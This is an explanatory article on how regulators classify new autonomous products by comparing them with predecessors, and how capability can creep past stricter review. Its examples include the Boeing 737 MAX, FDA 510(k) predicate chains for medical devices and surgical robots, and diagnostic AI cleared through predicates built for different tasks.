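# Incremental classification and the oversight of increasingly autonomous AI

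## How regulators classify a new autonomous system by comparing it with an old one

Incremental classification is the practice of placing a new product in a regulatory category by comparing it with an earlier product, or an earlier version of the same product, already in that category. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft, cars and software all do this in some form. The category determines how much evidence a manufacturer must produce before selling the product, from a short filing to clinical trials or a long programme of flight tests. The practice works less well for products that act with some independence of a human operator, because each new model may differ only slightly from the last while the product line as a whole moves from advising a person to acting in that person's place.

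Creep is growth in capability, autonomy or range of use over many small steps, none of which triggers a stricter category. The review threshold is the point at which a product must undergo a stricter form of assessment. A product line can change a great deal without any single step reaching this threshold.

### Why officials start from comparison

Rules attach to categories because nobody can write a rule for each product in advance. A legislature sets requirements for vehicles or medical devices, and somebody later has to decide whether a particular machine is one. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) treat the basic question as whether the new technology is similar enough to a predecessor to fall under the same regime. They argue that the answer depends on "legally salient characteristics", the traits that bear on the rule in question, rather than on general similarity. A wagon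 and an automobile both have four wheels, which may matter for a rule on axles but not for a speed limit. In 1916 a federal court in Montana declined to extend to an automobile a statute on the forfeiture of wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas. A judge who thought the statute's purpose was to stop the liquor could have decided otherwise. One machine can also belong in two categories. An increasingly autonomous truck might count as a vehicle under speed laws and as a servant when a court decides whether its parent company is liable for an accident.

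Lawyers and officials overwhelmingly prefer stretching an old category to making a new one. According to Crootof and Ard, they do so because stretching is simple to administer, saves money, and lets people who disagree about a law's ultimate purpose agree on a result. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's survey of 55 analogies for AI, also describes extension by analogy as easier and cheaper. It adds that a mere word can act as a legal "sorter", which is why social media platforms resist the label "media company". Labeling an AI system a "product" brings it under product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise while the system is still in development.

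Comparison also makes approval more predictable. A manufacturer that knows how its last model was approved knows roughly what the next one will need, and a reviewer can concentrate on what has changed. The results can be very good. US aircraft certification allows manufacturers to carry over unchanged parts of an approved design. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened after two crashes, still credited the certification process with a major role in an exemplary worldwide record of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

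Regulators run into trouble when they overlook an important difference between the new system and the old one. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rule for surface warships to submarines, requiring them to secure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before attacking it. But a submarine has no room for extra passengers and cannot safely escort a captured ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, though it still technically binds the treaty parties. That mistake was obvious at the time, but gradual creep from one comparison to the next is harder to see because each comparison may be fair when it is made. Crootof and Ard therefore want officials to re-examine their analogies regularly, since an early choice can determine which laws apply to a technology regardless of how people later use it, and can influence what engineers build next.

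### Four routes past a stricter review

AI systems can become more autonomous without a stricter review in at least four ways: through a chain of comparisons with older systems, a declared human supervisor, a declared narrow purpose, or updates after approval.

When each new product is compared with the one before it, the reference point moves. B is compared with A, C with B, and by the time H arrives, nobody compares it with A. US medical devices are a well-known example. A manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes how several such cycles can produce a device quite unlike the original. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that a finding of equivalence supports only the conclusion that the new device adds no new hazards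 and works at least as well as its predicate.

A system can stay in its old category if a human supervisor is formally in charge. For example, a car system that steers and controls speed remains driver assistance as long as a human must watch the road, however much of the driving the software has taken over. The supervisor's role can stay the same on paper while the actual job shrinks to waiting for a rare failure. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn policymakers against carelessly placing a human in the loop and urge them to regulate the human and the machine together as one system.

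A regulator that classifies a system by its declared narrow purpose relies on the manufacturer's own description. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sorts systems into four risk tiers by intended use and potential harm. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) objects that a companion robot comforting a grieving child lands in the same "limited risk" tier as an algorithm that suggests videos. Tying the tier to the stated use also allows creep, because a developer can make the underlying system far more capable, and customers can find wider uses for it, while the stated use stays the same.

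Developers can also change a system after approval by updating it, without releasing a new product. Regulators usually want to reassess a system only when a change is large enough, so it matters who judges the size of the change. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that a company uses internally and assesses in January. Through February, the company fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools. By March it may be a substantially different system, but the company does not have to disclose the changes if each one is immaterial under the company's own criteria.

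The routes combine easily. A car can receive updates that widen what its software does while the driver remains, officially, the supervisor.

Reclassification happens when a regulator or legislator moves a whole type of product to a higher or lower risk class. Like creep, it can leave a capable product under a light review, but with reclassification somebody has considered the total change and made a decision, on a known date, that others can challenge. The decision may also be a good one. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases in which the US Food and Drug Administration deregulated certain established types of medical device and not others. In the deregulated types, the quantity and quality of new technologies rose, more firms entered, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Rogers could measure these effects because each deregulation was a distinct event.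 Creep involves no such event, so its costs and benefits are much harder to measure.

### The arithmetic of small steps

Small differences can add up over a chain of comparisons or a run of updates, however carefully each step is checked, because similarity is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Weighs the same as" is transitive, but "weighs within one kilogram of" is not. A 10 kg box is within a kilogram of an 11 kg box, which is within a kilogram of a 12 kg box, but the first and last boxes differ by two kilograms.

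Write x₀ for the capability of the original product on some scale, xₖ for that of its k-th successor, and t for the tolerance. A regulator who compares each product only with the one before it checks that |xₖ − xₖ₋₁| ≤ t. After n steps this guarantees only that

|xₙ − x₀| ≤ n × t,

and the total reaches n × t whenever every step is as large as the tolerance allows and goes the same way. If the steps went up and down at random, the typical distance from the start would grow only with the square root of n, to a little under three tolerances after eight steps. But manufacturers do not change their products at random. They improve them, so the steps mostly add up.

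Percentage increases compound, which makes the problem slightly worse. Suppose a warehouse robot can work for 100 minutes without human help, and a regulator accepts any new model that can work at most 10% longer than its predecessor. After n increases of 10%, the newest model can work 1.1ⁿ times as long as the original. The last column applies a different rule, which caps working time at 50% above the original.

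| Successor | Unattended minutes | Growth over predecessor | Multiple of original | Within the cap? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 1.10 | Yes |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 1.21 | Yes |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 1.33 | Yes |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 1.46 | Yes |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 1.61 | No |
| 6 | 177 | 10% | 1.77 | No |
| 7 | 195 | 10% | 1.95 | No |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 2.14 | No |

Every model passes when compared with its predecessor, but the eighth works unattended for more than twice as long as the only model that anyone examined from scratch. The cap stops this growth because it compares each model with a fixed reference point, and the fifth model fails it. Making the permitted step smaller only delays the growth. At 5% a step, the total increase in unattended working time passes 50% on the ninth step, and the time has doubled by the fifteenth.

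Drug researchers call the same problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a negligible margin. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials, so that efficacy declines over time. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on trials of migraine prevention, again proposes fixing the reference point, by tying the margin at least partly to the older trials that tested the comparator drug against placebo.

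Capability can rarely be measured on a single scale. A new version of a robot may run unattended for no longer than the old one but have an added arm. A cap on unattended minutes would not cover that change, because a numerical cap applies only to what the regulator chose to measure.

Limited attention also helps small changes add up. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh quotes Aristotle on the fallacy that "if each part is little, then the whole is little" and explains why busy people commit it. Voters and legislators have little time, so they defer to others on small changes. Judges readily accept decisions close to earlier ones and save their scepticism for larger departures. A legal rule can then move from A to B to C to D even though the legal system would never have gone directly from A to D. People's choices also depend on the range of options.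 In one experiment, 50% of subjects chose a mid-level camera over a cheap one, and 72% chose it once the experimenters had added an expensive third. Each step shifts the range, so the next may look like the moderate choice. Volokh was writing about courts and legislatures, but a busy agency reviewer has much the same reasons to let a small difference pass. Volokh also concedes that it is often hard to tell whether the first step caused the last or the last would have come anyway.

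### When creep does harm

Many improvements in capability don't warrant stricter review. If a warehouse robot learns to stop sooner when somebody walks in front of it, it becomes more capable and less dangerous, and a longer review would only delay the improvement. Such improvements make failures rarer or milder without changing the task, the setting or the human's role.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by government agencies, argues that requiring full process for every minor adjustment would halt deployment. It proposes requiring notice only of material changes, those that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. *Silent Updates* (2026) would use measurements instead of the word "material". It would require a full re-evaluation when a benchmark score shifts beyond a set limit or a dangerous capability first appears, and only documentation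 or a logged disclosure for lesser changes. Either proposal can distinguish improvement from creep, but only if somebody measures change from the last full review rather than the last update, since each update may be too small to count on its own.

Showing that creep did harm requires evidence that the risk grew, that the review did not grow with it, and that a stricter review would probably have found the problem. If the risk did not grow, the changes were ordinary improvements. If the regulator tightened its review and still missed the fault, the category did not cause the harm. The third point is the hardest to establish because the stricter review never took place. The best evidence for it is a test that the stricter procedure already included and that the product would have failed.

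The Boeing 737 MAX comes close to meeting all three conditions. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 by amending the certificate of its predecessor, part of a line that began with a 1967 design. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show compliance for the changed parts and the areas they affected, and nobody had to reassess the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found that the FAA had followed the rule, and that the process was effective for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration or human factors.

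The risk grew with MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing designed it for high-speed turns and then modified it to act at low speeds as well, a change that the panel's chairman described as going from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". Erroneous data from a single sensor could trigger it, and this flaw contributed to the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019. The FAA's review did not keep up with these changes. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel as writing that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it.

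A stricter review would probably have caught the fault. Methods for assessing system integration and human factors already existed, and JATR found that the certification had used some of them only partly or not at all. The case is an imperfect example of incremental classification, though. According to Sean Broderick's Aviation Week article *JATR*, the FAA knew firsthand of critical changes to MCAS, but Boeing's poor paperwork kept agency experts who might have examined the system more closely from getting involved. A stricter category would have helped only if those experts had learned how MCAS had changed. The software also grew within a single development programme rather than over decades of successive models.

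## Medical devices cleared because they resemble earlier devices

US medical devices offer a longer record than the 737 MAX, with chains of comparison spanning decades and many manufacturers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares most of the new devices it reviews with an earlier device, called a predicate, and researchers can trace many of these links back through its public database.

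In 1976, Congress told the FDA to sort medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I holds low-risk products such as tongue depressors, and most of them need no review before sale. Most class II devices, which carry moderate risks, need a 510(k), a filing named after a section of the statute. Class III is for high-risk or novel devices. Most of these need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show directly, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

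The 510(k) is a much lighter review than premarket approval. *Left to Their Own Devices*, by Jonas Hines and colleagues, gives average review times for fiscal 2006 of 54 days for a 510(k) and 283 days for premarket approval. Only 10–15% of 510(k)s contained any clinical data. The 510(k) is also far more common. In 2022 the FDA cleared over 3,000 of them and authorized fewer than two hundred devices through all the other main routes combined, according to *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024).

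Class III devices did not always go through premarket approval, the stricter review. Types already on sale in 1976 could stay under 510(k) until the FDA required premarket approval for them, and by 2009 it had still not acted on 22 of 135 such types. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* cites a count by congressional auditors showing that from 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through 510(k) and granted premarket approval to about 170 original applications.

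### How the 510(k) test works

A manufacturer must file at least 90 days before it starts selling. The FDA then works through a series of questions, which it restates in its *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guidance document:

1. Is there a valid predicate? The manufacturer can name a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved down from class III, or one that the FDA cleared through an earlier 510(k).
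2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the new device fails.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, the new device is substantially equivalent. A significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features counts as a difference.
4. Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the new device fails.
5. Do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate? If so, the FDA clears it.

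None of the questions requires the FDA to look further back than the predicate in front of it.

Whether a new device counts as similar enough to an earlier one depends a lot on how broadly the FDA reads "intended use". Hines and colleagues describe the case of Menaflex, a collagen implant that the company ReGen designed to replace damaged knee cartilage. ReGen began a randomised trial to support premarket approval, and the implant showed no benefit on any of the three primary clinical measures. The company then filed a 510(k) instead, arguing that Menaflex was a surgical mesh. The FDA rejected two filings and cleared a third in December 2008, although one of its own reviewers had noted that no earlier mesh went into a weight-bearing joint. A year later the agency published a report criticising its own handling of the case, including its response to pressure from ReGen and the company's supporters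 in Congress.

With Menaflex, unusually, the trial for the stricter review had already taken place, and the device had failed it. (The failure was one of effectiveness. The trial did not show that the implant injured people.)

If the FDA finds a device not substantially equivalent, the manufacturer cannot sell it. The company can try again with a different argument, as ReGen did, or apply for premarket approval. It can also request De Novo classification, in which the FDA assesses the risk of a novel device without a predicate. Congress created De Novo in 1997 for low-risk devices, and at first only a device that had already failed a 510(k) could use it. Neuronetics took this route with a machine that treats depression with a magnetic field. The company had proposed electroconvulsive therapy, which sends a current through the brain to cause a seizure, as the predicate. The FDA refused to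 clear the machine on that basis. It then reached the market through De Novo for a narrower group of patients, which the company had picked out after its trial just missed statistical significance.

The De Novo pathway requires the FDA to evaluate a new kind of device without relying on its similarity to an earlier one, which a chain of 510(k)s never does. But the new device can then serve as a predicate for later 510(k)s, so each De Novo decision can also start a new chain.

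### A tumour test, a hip and a robot

In 2008 the FDA cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, which helps doctors work out where a cancer began. It measures gene activity in a tumour and compares the pattern with those of 15 common tumour types. Hines and colleagues found that its predicate was software from 2005 that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders by matching blood-test results to a database of patients. That software's predicate was a 1995 system that screens for illicit drugs.

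The chain of clearances went from drug screening to cancer diagnosis in only two steps. All three products use a computer to compare a sample with a stored library, but their errors have different consequences. A wrong match may lead to a false accusation in a drug screen and to treatment for the wrong cancer in a tumour test. The chain is good evidence that the FDA accepted a very abstract kind of similarity, but it doesn't show how well the test worked. Imaging software has made comparable jumps from one diagnostic task to another.

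Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of earlier devices behind DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, through five decades. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, by Charlotte Lefkovich and Sandra Rothenberg, summarises their findings. The ASR XL combined three characteristics that had never appeared together, and DePuy matched them to different predicates. Because the FDA regarded each of these earlier devices as safe, the new one reached patients without clinical testing. DePuy later had to recall it because it shed particles.

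The problem here was the combination of features. If a device takes three features from three different predicates, no patient has ever carried any two of them together. A reviewer can compare each feature correctly and still learn nothing about how the features behave together. The FDA has since rejected "split predicates", where a manufacturer takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another. It still lets manufacturers combine features from several predicates if those predicates share an intended use.

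A clinical trial might have caught the fault in the hip implant, but only if it had been large and long enough for the harm from the particles to show. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Menaflex that stricter review would have worked, although the harm to patients was much clearer.

The da Vinci Si, a surgical robot with instrument-holding arms that a surgeon controls, has a far larger family tree of predicates. The FDA cleared it in 2009. Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced its predicates, then the predicates of those, as far back as the public records went. They found 50 unique devices, the oldest of which was a 1981 machine for freezing tissue. The full tree has 2,618 entries because the same devices appear on many branches.

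These 50 devices fall under 15 product codes, which the FDA uses to group devices with the same intended use and technology. The code for surgical gauze covers a small surgical sponge that served as a predicate for a 1997 robot, which came with its own versions of basic surgical tools. Another code is for powered operating tables, but the device under it is called an "Endoscopic Positioning System", which suggests a much closer link to surgical robots than a table would have.

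### Finding creep with product codes

Comparing the engineering of 50 devices would take a very long time, even if manufacturers published the details, so Lefkovich and Rothenberg instead label each device in the family with its code and look for links where the code changes. Since a 510(k) requires the same intended use, a new device whose code differs from its predicate's deserves a closer look. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also sort the devices by the FDA's broader regulatory descriptions, which reduce the 15 codes to 11 groups and make general functions easier to see.

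The da Vinci map has five main branches, each dominated by one or two codes, such as those for tissue-freezing units or instruments that cut with electricity. The branches meet in a cluster of computer-controlled surgical systems. Lefkovich and Rothenberg read this as a sudden leap in complexity, in which one device took on functions that had developed separately. The robot is officially classified under "endoscope and accessories", which suggests a tool for looking inside the body, though surgeons operate with it. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also warn that a company could get a "step" device cleared mainly to serve as the predicate for a bigger leap later.

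The method has several blind spots:

- The FDA did not require public summaries that name predicates until the mid-2000s, so many links are missing.
- A code can change for administrative reasons. Lefkovich and Rothenberg did not establish who chose each code, or why.
- Nothing shows up when a product changes within its code. Seventeen of the 50 devices share the code for computer-controlled surgical systems, and if one of them had begun to act more independently of the surgeon, the map would look the same.
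- A change of code says nothing about danger, as the gauze shows.

The third gap matters most for autonomy, because a robot can take over more of an operation while it remains a computer-controlled surgical system.

Researchers who look for the evidence behind these clearances often find little. Liebeskind and colleagues, cited by Lefkovich and Rothenberg, traced the ancestry of robotic surgical systems and found clinical data for only 7.3% of the clearances and no supporting data for 27.9%. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) examined the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two were on sale before 1976, six had no public summary, and the other three had summaries without clinical data.

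### Have surgical robots become more autonomous?

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched FDA records from 2015 to 2023 and graded every surgical robot they found on a five-level scale. The surgeon continuously controls a Level 1 robot. A Level 2 robot carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task, and a Level 3 robot can also generate a plan for the individual patient. Level 4 and 5 robots act with still greater independence.

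Of 49 robots, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. None went higher. The FDA put all 49 in class II, and 44 of them arrived through 510(k). The seven robots above Level 1 were these:

| Robot | What it does itself | Level | Route | First clearance |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| CorPath GRX | Makes preset movements during heart and vessel procedures | 2 | 510(k) | 2012 |
| Senhance | Controls the camera and identifies anatomy | 2 | 510(k) | 2017 |
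| AquaBeam | Removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, following a treatment map | 2 | De Novo | 2017 |
| TMINI | Corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand in knee surgery | 2 | 510(k) | 2023 |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide | 3 | 510(k) | 2011 |
| ARTAS iX | Tracks and harvests hair follicles | 3 | 510(k) | 2011 |
| TSolution One | Plans the operation and mills bone while the surgeon watches | 3 | 510(k) | 2015 |

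All three Level 3 robots are more autonomous than the first surgical robot, an endoscope holder that the FDA cleared in 1993 as a class II device, but they were cleared by the same route. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because it regards the surgeon as having direct and continuous control. That description does not fit well when a machine mills bone under observation. The surgeon must still approve the plan, which helps keep the robot in the same category as earlier devices.

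The figures don't show a steady rise in autonomy, though. No new Level 3 robot appeared between 2016 and 2023, and most new robots were still at Level 1. Lee and colleagues also date each robot by its first clearance, but 15 of the 49 were first cleared before 2015 and later gained new capabilities. We therefore can't tell whether a robot such as the ARTAS had its present autonomy from the start or acquired it by small steps, which we would need to know to judge whether creep occurred.

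The FDA may also have reviewed more autonomous robots more strictly in practice than the formal route implies. Six of the seven robots above Level 1 had supporting clinical data, compared with 13 of the 42 at Level 1. But seven robots are too few to prove much, and the records don't show whether the FDA required the data or the companies volunteered them.

The grades depend on the scale used. *Surgery 4.0*, a review that uses a six-level scale, places bone-milling robots and the lasers that reshape the cornea at level 4. The public record can also omit features that companies advertise. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers promoted machine-learning features that did not appear in the robots' FDA summaries.

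RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise of autonomous*, a report on a December 2026 meeting, gives a newer count of more than 50 FDA-authorised robotic systems but does not break it down by level. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* still uses the breakdown from Lee and colleagues and identifies no Level 4 or 5 robot in clinical use.

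A robot's cleared uses can also expand. In December 2025 the FDA cleared the da Vinci SP, a later model, for nipple-sparing mastectomy, again through 510(k). A patient-safety group has petitioned the agency to withdraw clearance for that use until long-term data on cancer outcomes exist (listed on congress.wiki as *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675*, 2026).

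The FDA has begun to address autonomy as a separate subject. In September 2026 it issued draft guidance on surgical robots and announced a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. It wants to finalise the guidance within its 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. For devices that use generative AI, the agency has suggested basing requirements on both clinical significance and level of autonomy. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI* stresses that this is a discussion paper and sets no current rules. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that Level 4 and 5 robots might go into class III, which would set a level of autonomy at which surgical robots face stricter review.

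### What recalls show about harm

The best statistics on harm come from two studies in the January 2023 issues of the medical journal *JAMA*. Both test whether a device's later recall can be predicted from its predicates.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) began with 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I, which is unrelated to risk class I, is the FDA's most serious kind of recall, for faults with a high probability of grave injury or death. They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. This is legal. A predicate becomes invalid if the FDA takes it off the market or a court condemns it, but a recall by its maker alone does not invalidate it. Compared with matched controls, devices that relied on predicates with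 a Class I recall had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

Alexander Everhart led the other study, described in a University of Minnesota research brief. His team used software to extract predicates from the public documents of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, companies had recalled 4,007 of them (11.4%), counting only the two more serious classes of recall. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled. Fewer than 1% of devices cited that many, so the confidence interval is wide, from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

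Neither study can show that a bad predicate causes a recall. Some kinds of device fail more often than others, and a new infusion pump usually has an older one as its predicate. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault and a company acting on it.

More importantly, inheriting a fault from a recalled predicate is nearly the opposite of creep. Creep happens when a device ends up too different from the first one in its chain, and neither team measured that difference. Everhart's team did find that one standard deviation more predicates was associated with a rise in recalls of 1.25 percentage points. That fits the worry about combinations like the metal hip, but the effect is small, and complicated devices may both need more predicates and break more often.

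Unexpectedly, devices in Everhart's data had slightly fewer recalls when their newest predicate was older. This may be because an old predicate has a long safety record, or because it belongs to a kind of device that hardly changes.

The FDA could use these patterns whatever their cause. Zhalechian and colleagues trained a model on more than 31,000 submissions to estimate recall risk from what the FDA knows at the time of filing. Given one device that was later recalled and one that was not, the model ranks the recalled one as riskier 78% of the time. In their simulation, a policy that sent only the uncertain cases to human experts cut the recall rate by about a third and the agency's workload by 40%.

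Recall rates can't show how much good premarket approval does. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), which mostly reflects how many devices take that route. Device for device, however, the recall rate was 2.7 times as high among those with premarket approval, and the rate of high-risk recalls was 7.3 times as high. This doesn't mean that the stricter review makes devices less safe, since the devices that go through it, such as heart valves and pacemakers, are more dangerous to begin with than most 510(k) devices. A study of 193 devices with premarket approval, which RAPS covers in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, found that few characteristics of the devices or their premarket trials were significantly associated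 with later recalls. The study concluded that regulators also need to watch devices closely after approval.

### The dispute over equivalence

In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body that is now the National Academy of Medicine, argued that no adjustment could turn the 510(k) process into a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. The Supreme Court had described the 510(k) in 1996 as "focused on equivalence, not safety". The oldest predicates never had to undergo clinical testing, and if a predicate was never tested, findings that later devices are equivalent to it don't show that any of them is safe or effective.

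The FDA responded to the recall studies by citing fewer than 150 recalls in five years against more than 120,000 devices, according to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*. That count must cover only the most serious recalls, since Everhart's team found thousands. It is still a fair defence of the ordinary 510(k), which covers a slightly better version of a familiar device. It is less useful for judging the rare device at the end of a long chain of earlier devices, because a low average can hide a few bad cases.

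Manufacturers argue for equal treatment. ReGen maintained that Menaflex was entitled to the same light review as the meshes before it, and told an FDA committee to judge it as a mesh and "not the ultimate clinical outcome". The implant had just failed its trial, but ReGen was describing the 510(k) test accurately. A better argument for the process is that it gets improvements to patients quickly. Even Lefkovich and Rothenberg, who set out to detect creep, think small amounts of it are necessary, since a rule that allowed only identical devices would end innovation. They would have the FDA ask for extra evidence, perhaps a small clinical trial, when a device differs greatly from the one before it in the chain.

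The FDA's own proposals are more modest. In 2018 it considered publishing the names of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push manufacturers towards newer ones. It dropped the focus on age after public comments, partly because an old implant may have valuable long-term safety data. (Predicate expiry, a stronger version of the idea, survives among proposals from outside.) The 2023 draft guidance instead recommends choosing a predicate that:

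- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- has performed as safely as expected, or better;
- has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use;
- has had no recall because of its design.

This advice directly addresses the problem that Kadakia and colleagues measured. It would do little about creep, because a manufacturer could follow all four recommendations at every step and still end up with a device very different from the original. The FDA also says in the draft that it does not intend to change how it evaluates substantial equivalence, and manufacturers would be free to ignore the advice.

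The draft has since made little visible progress. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* left it on the "Under Construction" list, below the documents the agency planned to publish that year. Related guidance on clinical data in 510(k)s and on evidence for implants was on the same list. According to the same document, the agency aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of public comments. For the guidance on predicates, that period ends in December 2026.

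## Diagnostic AI that traces its clearance to a different task

AI software that reads medical images goes through the same 510(k) process as metal hips and surgical robots. In several cases, the FDA has cleared a program because it resembled one that was designed to detect a different disease in a different part of the body.

Almost all medical AI in the United States takes this route. Of the 1,430 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices that were authorised from 1995 to the end of 2025, 1,376 (96%) came through 510(k) and 1,094 were in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The list had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

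The FDA distinguishes four kinds of software that help clinicians interpret images. Triage software flags a scan that looks urgent so that somebody reads it sooner. Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, it may not mark or point to a specific place in the image. Detection software directs the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal, as RAPS's *CDRH Down Classifies Some Radiological Imaging* explains. Diagnosis software assesses a lesion, for example by estimating how likely it is to be cancer. Detection-with-diagnosis software finds and assesses abnormalities. A clinician still makes the final decision with all four, so adapting a program to another body part widens its use but doesn't make it more autonomous.

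### From wrist fractures to breast cancer

OsteoDetect, made by Imagen Technologies, checks X-rays of adults for breaks at the wrist end of the radius, one of the two forearm bones. The FDA authorised it through De Novo on 24 May 2018. Innolitics' *OsteoDetect*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes a study in which 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software. Their average AUC was 0.840 without it and 0.889 with it. AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with the condition as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The FDA warns in the summary that OsteoDetect is not designed to detect any other fracture.

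A De Novo decision also creates a new type of device, and the FDA defined this type far more broadly than Imagen's tool, which was built for one kind of break in one bone. The type covers software that helps to detect, locate and characterise "fracture, lesions, or other disease-specific findings" on medical images, which could include a tumour anywhere in the body. Hyman (2018) reported the new definition that June in *FDA Defines Radiological Computer Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software*.

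ScreenPoint Medical, a Dutch company, used that latitude 34 days after the decision, when it filed a 510(k) for Transpara and named OsteoDetect as the predicate. Transpara marks suspicious areas on screening mammograms and scores each exam from 1 to 10. In its summary, which Innolitics also reproduces, ScreenPoint acknowledged that the two products detect different findings, process different images and serve different patients, but argued that these differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. Both products help a clinician locate and characterise abnormalities, and neither replaces the clinician's own review. The FDA cleared Transpara in November 2018.

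*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from Stanford radiologists, traces the devices descended from OsteoDetect. One of them, the breast program Transpara, became the most common predicate for detection-with-diagnosis software, and its branch has eight breast devices and one for prostate cancer. Another breast program, PowerLook Tomo Detection, also used OsteoDetect as its predicate. Four descendants of OsteoDetect detect fractures, as it does. One of these, BoneView, became the predicate for Critical Care, which looks for collapsed lungs.

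This family does not fit the pattern of small steps that add up, because the move from bone to breast was a single large step. The FDA took it openly, with the differences recorded in the filing. Most later breast programs used another breast program as their predicate, which is a much better comparison.

### How often the task changed

Youssef and colleagues searched the FDA's database for radiological AI cleared through 510(k) by October 2023. They excluded 200 programs for managing and processing images and kept the 98 that help clinicians interpret them. They took each product's intended purpose and its predicate's number from the public summary, then used the numbers to trace the product back to a parent device.

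| Kind of software | Devices | Parent | Parent's task | Mismatches with the predicate |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Triage | 67 | Viz.AI's stroke tool | Flagging possible strokes | 0 |
| Detection | 6 | RapidScreen RS-2000 | Marking lung nodules | 0 |
| Diagnosis | 8 | QuantX | Assessing breast lesions | 6 |
| Detection with diagnosis | 17 | OsteoDetect (QuantX for two) | Finding wrist fractures | 4 |

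All 25 products that diagnose therefore descend from just two parents. That sounds alarming, but it mostly follows from the way De Novo works. The first device of a new type is the only one that later companies can name until the FDA clears a second, so a type will usually have a single ancestor. The mismatches are more informative. Ten products had a different clinical function from the predicate that their makers named, out of 25 or 26. (Youssef and colleagues give the size of the detection-with-diagnosis group as 17 in one place and 18 in another.)

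The QuantX family, which began with a product the FDA authorised in 2017, changed task more often. QuantX's device type covers diagnostic software for "lesions suspicious of cancer" on several kinds of image, according to eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. Companies have used this type for prostate lesions and lung nodules, which fit that description, but two other products fit it badly. Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS, whose predicate was QuantX, looks for bleeding inside the skull, according to Youssef and colleagues. EchoGo Pro looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound, while its predicate, Koios DS for Breast, looks for breast lesions on ultrasound.

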